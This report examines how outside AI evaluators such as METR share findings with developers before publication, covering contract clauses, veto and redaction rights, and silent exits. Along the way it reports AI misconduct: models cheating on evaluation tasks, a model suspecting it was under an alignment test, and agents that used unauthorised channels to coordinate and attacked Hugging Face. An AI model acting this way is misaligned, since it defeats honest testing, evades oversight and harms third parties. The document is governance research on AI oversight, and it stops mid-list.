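# Sharing AI audit findings with developers before publication: response time, approval rights and what gets criticised

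## How an outside evaluation reaches the public

Outside evaluators test an AI model, or check claims about its safety, without working for the developer, the company that built it. Most of their work concerns the dangers of the strongest models: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that deceive people or escape human control. When a model is not yet public, the developer normally reads the findings before the public does and often has some say over what the public gets to read.

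Outside evaluators include non-profits, companies, government bodies and academics. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, listed those who tested its 2025 model o3 in a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. METR, another non-profit, measured how much o3 could do on its own and whether it cheated on its tasks. Apollo Research tested it for scheming and strategic deception, and the firm Pattern Labs tested its skill at attacking computer networks. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also had early access, mainly to test cyber and biological capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Academics often work less closely with developers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI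 Transparency Report*, for instance, scores the company on what it discloses about matters such as its training data.

Probably none of this amounts to an audit, which checks a model or company against a claim or standard. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) complained that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" as if they were the same thing. She suggested asking instead how independent the work is, meaning whether the developer controls which systems the evaluator examines, which questions it may ask, and how much of the findings anyone else sees.

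In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, online by May 2024, METR wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, in which it had no right to disclose the findings outside the companies and too little access for a proper evaluation. Two years later, METR had much better access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still warned that the public should not take the test for "robust formal oversight" (METR, 2026). The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" claim more than the science can yet support, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control.

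### With the developer and without

Before release, a model sits on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. That access usually comes with a non-disclosure agreement. Developers also choose when the testing happens and how deep it goes. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers can also choose to have no outside testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Elon Musk's company xAI answered that it had commissioned none before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to name its evaluators.

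An outside evaluator can instead review a developer's own risk report, checking the developer's argument that its models are safe enough, often with access to some private evidence. In an October 2025 pilot, METR also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions in the public version, and found that on balance it did. These reviews have since expanded towards inspecting the company itself. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access".

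Once a model is public, an evaluator can test it without asking anyone. METR labels each entry on its list of model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of fifteen entries between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve are partnerships. The other three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. The "Partnership" label doesn't show whether the developer only supplied early access or could have stopped the report. To find out, a reader has to open each report and look for METR's note on independence.

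Limits on publication depend mostly on the information an evaluator receives, and less on the model itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model, but need OpenAI's consent to publish results from the pre-release period. An evaluator could in principle wait for launch day, repeat the test and publish freely, but it would have less access and its results would come too late to influence the launch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk, none of which ordinary customers get.

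### One review, from March to May 2026

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has an appendix with many dates, which makes the steps easier to follow. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR agreed to review that argument.

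METR and Anthropic signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement under which Anthropic would read the review before publication, chiefly to redact sensitive information. METR could say publicly if anything was redacted. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also held a general veto. A developer has the most power when the agreement is made, because it can decline to have a review at all.

**Examination.** The developer chooses much of what the evaluator sees at this step. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement, and the team questioned Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. Five had first given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

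Developers also help set up model tests. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI said it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from a model and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This is sensible because a poor set-up makes a model look weaker than it is, but the choice of set-up can change results a lot. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. With the Codex set-up, the estimate fell below an hour. In the same report, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and stated that it had not verified them.

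METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. A developer that receives a draft can correct mistakes, dispute findings, provide more evidence, or start repairing its own document. This stage can be much shorter. METR's Lucas Sato has mentioned an interim report on GPT-5 that went to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the public report.

One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had miscounted when it wrote that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, because one had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and on 27 April it sent over two versions of its review. The original addressed the Risk Report as it stood. METR wrote the updated version as though Anthropic had already made the corrections, so it moved the miscount from the list of issues to an appendix, along with a smaller complaint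 about a missing word.

On 8 May METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original to readers. Anthropic had redacted nothing and had not used its veto. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's record in public use. Publication came nine weeks after the first private documents and 44 days after Anthropic learned of METR's specific objections.

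Findings from pre-release tests often appear inside the developer's own launch document, the system card. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could "review and edit", and signed off on the final text, which was published with the card on 22 September. The developer also writes the rest of the card. In the summary at the front of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic described outside testing as consistent with its own judgement of the model's research abilities. METR's text includes a caution that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but the front summary leaves out the caution.

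The developer also largely sets the timetable. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they appeared with the model's system card on 9 November, 47 days later. By then METR had published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

### Degrees of control

Arrangements like these range roughly from ones where the developer learns of the findings when the public does to ones where it can withdraw from the evaluation without the public knowing.

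| Level | What the developer can do before publication | If it dislikes the findings |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | It answers in public afterwards |
| Notice | Learn what is coming, and when | It prepares a reply |
| Comment | Read a courtesy draft and suggest corrections | The evaluator weighs the objections and can publish regardless |
| Redaction | Remove specific information, usually confidential | The conclusions appear, perhaps without the evidence behind them |
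| Approval | Refuse consent | The findings may never appear |
| Silent exit | Leave the assessment | The public does not learn that it took part |

Real contracts can combine these levels or fall between them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI selected four different publication arrangements and added that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Joint editing, as with Opus 5.5, falls between comment and approval. The terms between the same two parties can also change quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR on 20 October. Anthropic could veto or redact that review, but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed sixteen days later. For that report, METR described only a right to redact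 non-public information, with METR free to disclose that Anthropic had used it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Silent exit comes last because it removes any trace of a disagreement, which a veto does not necessarily do. During the spring review, for example, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if none had ever appeared.

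A developer's right to respond to findings is easily confused with a right to block them, because both begin with the developer reading a draft. A right to respond lets the developer object, supply missing facts or publish a rebuttal next to the findings, while a right to block lets it prevent findings from being published. The two can be hard to separate in practice, as the GPT-5.6 Sol test shows. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's confidentiality review was to check for trade secrets and other non-public material, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, consistent with the approval clauses it published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

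In its report on Sol, METR said it had caught the model cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested on the same set-up, and OpenAI did not use its veto. This is decent evidence that approval rights do not always produce bland reports. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the public would not see a report that a developer had blocked. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model also has a reason to soften its wording before anyone asks, and outsiders cannot measure this effect.

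The case for early sharing is still strong. Evaluators make mistakes, and the developer is often the only party that knows enough to spot them. Anthropic's comments on the October review led Jurkovic and colleagues to improve their methodology and some wording, with no change to their conclusions. Early sharing can also let a developer fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it. But it also gives the developer time to prepare its own account and, depending on the contract, the means to alter or stop the evaluator's. Even an honest correction can change what readers notice. In the executive summary of its updated spring review, METR says it "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the miscount appears only in a footnote and the appendix. METR had listed the miscount as a significant issue in the original executive summary.

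## What a developer can block by contract

A developer's power to stop a report comes from the contract that the evaluator signs to get access. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but on 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release.

OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, and they probably come from at least two agreements. In two passages, the evaluator is a "Supplier" that performs services for OpenAI, while another passage uses the terms "Researcher", "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party". A given evaluator may not have signed all of these clauses. The excerpts are safest to read as two sets of terms, one for suppliers and one for researchers.

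### What the clauses cover

Under OpenAI's supplier terms, the evaluator either keeps the right to publish its work or gets that right back from OpenAI as a licence, depending on the contract. Either way, three conditions apply. The use must not be commercial, so a testing firm could put its results in a paper but could not sell them to an insurer, for example. The publication must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing.

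An evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish even after removing everything confidential. The published wording sets no criteria or deadline for OpenAI's decision, so OpenAI could block a report by not answering. Other parts of the contract might limit this power, since OpenAI marked an omission at the start of the clause.

OpenAI defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers anything the evaluator learns on the job about the company's business, products, technology or research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another passage adds non-public models and their outputs. An unreleased model's answers to an evaluator's questions are therefore OpenAI's confidential information, and so is the evaluator's count of how many answers were dangerous.

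Whether a model counts as non-public depends on its status on the day the evaluator proposes to publish, not on the day of the test. This helps evaluators, because a model can become public in between. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot, so the tested snapshot may still count as non-public if the developer launches a different one.

The researcher terms are more generous. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. A researcher can also publish non-commercial work if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if it uses a version OpenAI has made generally available.

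Both sets of terms exempt information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it got legitimately from someone else. The researcher terms also allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but the researcher must try to keep them narrow and let the other side take part in the proceedings. Neither set, as published, makes an exception for urgent safety warnings.

### Three findings and when they come free

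Suppose an evaluator gets access to an unreleased model on 1 March, and the developer launches a version of it on 1 May. In March the model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks. In May the evaluator repeats the test on the public version, which completes only 15, perhaps because it refuses more often. The developer also admits in a private questionnaire that staff check only a small share of the model's work, and the evaluator concludes from this that the developer would probably miss sabotage by its own model.

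The developer could block publication of the March result under either set of terms, at least until launch. If the public model is the exact version the evaluator tested, the result stops being confidential under the researcher terms on 1 May. The supplier terms are less clear, because the model would no longer count as non-public but the result would still be work product, which is itself confidential and needs approval. If the developer launched a different version, the researcher terms would keep the March result confidential for two years, or longer if it would reveal a trade secret. The supplier excerpts show no end date.

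Evaluators often test versions that the public never gets. METR received an early snapshot of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned only on 11 November that OpenAI regarded the later one as final. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also tested a version without the usual guardrails. Under the published wording, a launch would not lift the restriction on results from the early snapshot or the version without those guardrails.

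The developer almost certainly could not block the May result. The researcher terms permit it for non-commercial use, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators do not need approval to test released models. Read strictly, the supplier terms might still cover a rerun that the evaluator does as part of the contracted work, but they are very unlikely to cover one it runs later as an ordinary customer.

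Even then, the evaluator could report 15 successes, but not that the number had fallen from 40. The supplier terms also forbid using confidential information for anything except the contracted services, so an evaluator that chose its public tests because of what it saw in March would arguably be in breach.

The conclusion about sabotage is the easiest to block. The developer could still block it after the model launches, because it depends on a questionnaire answer about the company, not the model. Publishing the conclusion without the answer would probably not help, since OpenAI's right over METR's Sol report extended to conclusions that depended on non-public information. Under the researcher terms, the developer's right to block the conclusion would end two years after it gave the answer, unless the answer was a trade secret. Under the supplier excerpts, the right would last until the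 information became public some other way.

A two-year block on publication is long compared with the pace of model releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o evaluation to August 2024 and its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to June 2026. If OpenAI had blocked a finding about GPT-4o under a two-year clause, Sol would have been out before the public could read it.

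One conclusion in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rests partly on information that OpenAI shared in confidence. METR wanted an upper limit on the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that OpenAI's models might complete half the time by April 2026. Its own projection was 13 hours 25 minutes, assuming that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days before releasing them. METR chose a more cautious limit of 20 hours, and the confidential information made it surer of that figure. In the published table of OpenAI's assurances, the entry for this point is that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions", so readers can follow the projection but can't check how that information supports the 20-hour limit.

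### How OpenAI has used its right

OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before METR published it on 7 August 2025. Sato wrote in a later online comment that METR had redacted further details and the exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and extra context about METR's interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, as METR had already stated in the report's note on independence. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

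The checklist is probably the biggest loss for readers. METR used it to ask the developer about things that could make test results misleading, such as whether training had suppressed some of the model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's answers among the reasons for METR's increased confidence in its GPT-5 results. So the redactions didn't change METR's conclusions, but they removed some of the detail readers need to judge them. In its autumn 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR also said it was currently unable to publish Anthropic's answers to a similar checklist.

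OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's posts on its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, seven months later in June 2026, Sol. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material. METR described this arrangement in almost identical notes on the two evaluations and reported no change to its conclusions either time. It also said it was free to publish the parts of the Sol evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

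OpenAI itself describes a slightly broader purpose for its reviews, writing that it approves outside assessments to ensure "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Checking for accuracy is probably harmless in most cases, but it can become a way of approving conclusions. If an evaluator writes that a developer's monitoring is weak, for example, the developer may sincerely believe the sentence is false.

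An informal understanding is also harder to enforce than a contract. OpenAI's lawyers could later take a different view, and METR would have little recourse. But METR has described the understanding in print twice, so ignoring it would embarrass OpenAI.

Some of METR's most important conclusions about Sol depended on information from OpenAI. METR's own tests did not settle how capable Sol was. The model cheated so often that the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR therefore used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and would not fully automate AI research. The internal incidents OpenAI had reported also reassured METR somewhat, because they suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour.

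OpenAI allowed publication of these reassuring conclusions, but it could have blocked worrying ones drawn from the same private material. Readers of the Sol report therefore have to trust that OpenAI didn't do so, as well as trusting METR's judgement.

OpenAI names two other reports that were published after it reviewed them, Apollo Research's on the model o1 and the security firm Irregular's on GPT-5. Apollo's later work on GPT-5.5 suggests that results that are awkward for a developer can still be published. In Apollo's tests, the model understood that a high score might lead to some of its abilities being removed or its release being blocked. The model still answered correctly, but when Apollo read its reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI cited this as useful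 reporting, because it gives readers a reason to be cautious about the good result.

In the same guidance, OpenAI recommended that reports describe the tested system, the budget and the validity checks in some detail, as far as security and confidentiality concerns allow. It did not discuss who should have the final say over publication.

### Terms at other developers

OpenAI has also taken part in an assessment without an approval right. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information about how they use AI agents internally. None of the four had the right to approve the public report, though each could decide which of its own non-public information the report included. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on contracts that had required it to submit reports for approval. The report came out on 19 May 2026.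 Five weeks later, METR published its Sol evaluation, which again required OpenAI's approval.

What a developer can block depends more on the particular agreement than on the company. METR's reports show how much these terms have varied, although the reports cover only one evaluator.

| Published | METR report | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation | OpenAI: approve or refuse |
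| 8 May 2026 | Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report | Anthropic: redact or veto |
| 19 May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Four developers: redact their own information or withdraw silently, with no veto |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | OpenAI: approve or refuse |
| September to November 2026 | Summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic: review and edit, with METR signing off |
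| 20 October 2026 | Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic: redact or veto |
| 5 November 2026 | Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and a review of the August Risk Report | Anthropic: redact, with METR free to disclose it |

Joint editing is the hardest of these arrangements to classify. METR's sign-off stops Anthropic from attributing statements to METR that it hasn't approved, but does not by itself let METR keep a sentence that Anthropic refuses to print in its own system card. Whether METR can keep such a sentence matters most when the evidence is private. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Under a contract like OpenAI's, the developer could have blocked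 nearly all of that assessment.

The press reported the change in Anthropic's terms in October, when the company began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put more weight on Anthropic's power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both points are correct for the new arrangement, but Anthropic had not given up its veto over everything METR wrote. It held a veto over a review that METR published on the same day as the EconoTimes article.

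The reports of 5 November suggest what an evaluator can publish once the veto is gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of these reports, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other internal data.

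METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

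This criticism depends on a document that the public could not see. A developer with OpenAI's contractual rights could have blocked the criticism, but METR did not need Anthropic's permission to publish it. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have blocked it if given the same rights, since Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's spring review.

### For and against an approval right

The best reason to let a developer check a draft is that useful evaluations involve secrets. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. A report on a model's skill with biological weapons, for example, could give a malicious reader useful information.

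METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five redactions. Anthropic had justified four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had a minor objection to the labels, because one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It still thought that publishing any of the five would have had a downside for Anthropic without helping the public much in understanding the risk. However, Anthropic was redacting its own document, so these cuts are weak evidence of how a developer would treat an outsider's criticism.

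Developers can also catch factual errors, and they may refuse access if they have no control over publication. METR makes a similar point about access in its notes on the OpenAI evaluations. It accepted weaker terms so that it could try out the practical side of outside testing without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

Most of these reasons support something narrower than a veto. Redaction can remove trade secrets and hazardous detail, and a right to comment can deal with errors. Only the argument about access seems to require a veto, and the Frontier Risk Report is fairly good evidence against that argument, because four large developers took part without a veto. They could leave silently, though, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

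A fair argument for approval rights is that a conclusion can itself give away a secret. If an evaluator reports that a company's models are improving at twice their earlier rate, as METR did of Anthropic in November, competitors learn something even without the data. Redaction and approval are therefore not perfectly separate. A developer with the right to redact any non-public information could read that right broadly enough to remove the conclusion too. Unless the contract bars the developer from redacting the main conclusions about risk, the evaluator would again be relying on goodwill.

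The main argument against approval rights is that they distort the record even if developers rarely use them. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 assessments and five reach damaging conclusions. If developers block two of those five, only three of the 18 published reports are damaging, and the share falls from a quarter to a sixth. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many reports are missing or why. They also have to discount the reassuring reports, since they can't tell whether a worrying one would have been published.

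Outsiders could correct for some of this if they knew which evaluations were under way and on what terms, because they could then ask why a report had not appeared. OpenAI's supplier terms make this harder by treating the agreement itself as confidential. METR's notes on independence help because they describe what the developer could have done as well as what it did.

How approval rights affect what evaluators write is harder to determine. METR admitted that its wish to keep good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, though it stood by its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. No developer could veto that report, so a veto didn't cause this caution, but an evaluator that also needs approval presumably has more reason to be careful.

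Confidentiality also limits who can criticise a draft. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay written from inside the METR project, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence for the Frontier Risk Report for months. Once the group got through the redactions and could talk to more colleagues, new considerations and ways of looking at the problem came up. This weakens the argument that developer review makes reports more accurate, because the developer may correct some mistakes while confidentiality keeps out people who would have found others.

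A developer can also withhold redacted material from a parliament. After the November assessment, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for its redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that the information was highly sensitive commercially and could speed up other developers. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Without the full report, the committee could not check METR's main conclusions, even though Anthropic had no veto over them.

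On balance, the case for a limited right to redact looks strong, but the case for a general approval right looks weak. Developers would still have a lot of power without a veto. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a check. METR then published its disagreements with Anthropic in November, which shows that it can contradict the company in public, but Gyges is right that its access is voluntary.

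## Redactions, courtesy drafts and silent exits

A developer without a veto can still remove facts from a report or pull out before publication. METR's Frontier Risk Report is the best-documented example, because METR explained how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and listed the weaknesses in its process. The report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could have started running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would have been to stop them.

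### From four private reports to one public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. It also told METR what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR wrote a single public report about all four companies from the remaining material.

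METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before it planned to publish, and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct details or add information. The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

The companies had used most of their influence before the courtesy draft went out. METR is right that nobody had to approve the report, but each company had already approved the non-public evidence about itself. Suppose a company had told METR about an agent that used a password it wasn't supposed to have. The company could have withheld this fact when it chose which ones to release. METR could still have written that agents sometimes break rules, but readers would have had less reason to believe it. A week before publication, the company could only have asked METR to reword the sentence.

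METR designed the exercise around companies rather than particular models, so it didn't have to fit a launch date. This gave developers less control over timing than they have when findings appear in a system card. But nine weeks is still a long time in this field. METR expected that within months, agents would be able to make an unauthorised operation substantially harder to shut down.

### What the redaction summary tells readers

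Near the top of the report, METR stated that, except where it had noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR flagged a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The statement therefore means that METR didn't think the other removals mattered much, and the companies may still have removed a lot.

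METR admitted that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it had not flagged the removals. Each may have been minor, but an anecdote about what an agent did can persuade a reader in a way that a general claim can't. Several minor removals could also add up to an important omission, which an evaluator might miss if it considers them one at a time.

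METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. A fact could therefore disappear if a company removed it and METR decided the removal wasn't worth contesting or flagging to readers. This was most likely to happen to facts of middling importance, since METR would presumably have contested the removal of the most important ones or at least told readers they were missing.

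Some of the other limits are easier to defend. Leaving out weak and marginal claims, for example, is normally good editing. But METR mentioned doing this only for unflattering claims, so readers can't tell whether it was as strict with weak but flattering ones.

METR avoided comparing the companies and let them anonymise facts about themselves. Suppose three companies check their agents' work carefully and the fourth doesn't. The public could learn from an anonymised report that one of the four has a problem, but not which one, so the careful companies would share suspicion that should fall on the fourth. A regulator would also learn little about where to look first. However, the four competitors would probably not have shared this much with an evaluator that planned to rank them. METR recommended that future assessments have clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the evaluator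 and to the public.

### Leaving without a trace

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of some of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that step, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then leave.

This could mislead readers. Suppose 100 companies join an assessment and 20 of them have a damaging finding. Half of those 20 leave, and so do 5% of the other 80.

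| | Damaging finding | No damaging finding | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Leave silently | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Stay | 10 | 76 | 86 |

At the start, 20% of the companies have a damaging finding. Among those that stay, 10 out of 86 do, or about 12%. This calculation is not evidence that any company left METR's pilot.

The distortion comes from the difference between the two exit rates. If 5% of each group left, the share would stay at 20%, but if 90% of the companies with damaging findings left, it would fall below 3%.

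The table also shows why a company would want to leave silently. Ten of the 14 companies that leave have a damaging finding, so the public would have good reason to suspect any company it knew had left. That suspicion would be unfair to the other four, which might have left because a lawyer objected or because the work took too much staff time. Silent exits protect all 14 from suspicion, including the ten with damaging findings.

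The real pilot has only four named participants, so percentages aren't very informative. But losing even one company could matter a lot, because METR drew conclusions about the group as a whole. The developer xAI, for example, is not among the participants, and readers can't tell whether METR never asked it or whether it declined or left.

Asking METR's staff probably wouldn't settle the matter, because METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with developers. The policy also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, since this can reveal information by exclusion.

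The right to leave probably also affected the companies that stayed. A company could still withdraw while discussing with METR which facts METR could publish. If METR pushed too hard for one fact, it risked losing everything else the company had shared. METR also gave its need for good relationships as a reason for offering the silent exit.

Allowing silent exits was probably worth it for a first attempt, because the process had no established template and a company that left would still have had METR's private findings to act on. The option would be harder to justify a second time, when companies know what to expect. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

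### When the evaluator reviews the redactions

Anthropic redacts its own risk reports, and METR has sometimes commented on those redactions in its reviews. METR's *Updates* page lists five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), looked closely at the redactions themselves. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted text and asked it to comment on four things:

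- how much Anthropic had redacted, and what kind of information
- whether the reasons it gave in public were good ones
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small and covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which METR valued because it gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere.

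METR found that two pieces of redacted information were material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into training Claude Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The other was what had changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the details should stay private, and at its suggestion Anthropic told readers that it had shared them with METR. Part of the case relied on the compute estimate, which METR could not directly verify.

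The same review is good evidence that letting an outsider ask about unpublished material helps. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real reasons out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether they would answer differently, but it had done only one interview by the time it published.

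An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points, although some of the issues in it were new. METR published the earlier counts but not the earlier list. It was more open the next year. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the version of Anthropic's report that METR received on 3 March, and METR published it together with a separate review of the 11 February version. METR did much the same with its two reviews in May.

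Reviewing redactions doesn't help much when the developer leaves information out entirely. For the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence in a separate supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave the non-public evidence out. The public report had no black bars to show readers that this evidence was missing. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to avoid scrutiny, but another developer could do so by moving sensitive material into a supplement, and a rule that covered only redactions would not apply.

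### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents found a way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

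OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI redacted something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about it. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important redaction, the summary at the top of the report would include a warning. The published summary contained no such warning.

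This worked better than the process for the Frontier Risk Report, because readers could see many of the redactions in place. For example, they could see that the private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, and that OpenAI had limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Losing the original wording matters when the question is what the agents were thinking, especially as the investigators were not always sure what a passage meant.

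The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the redactions did. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add, and ruled out all others, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were good enough.

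Only a day before this agreement, METR had published its own list of what an investigation like this should cover. Three topics on that list were left out:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
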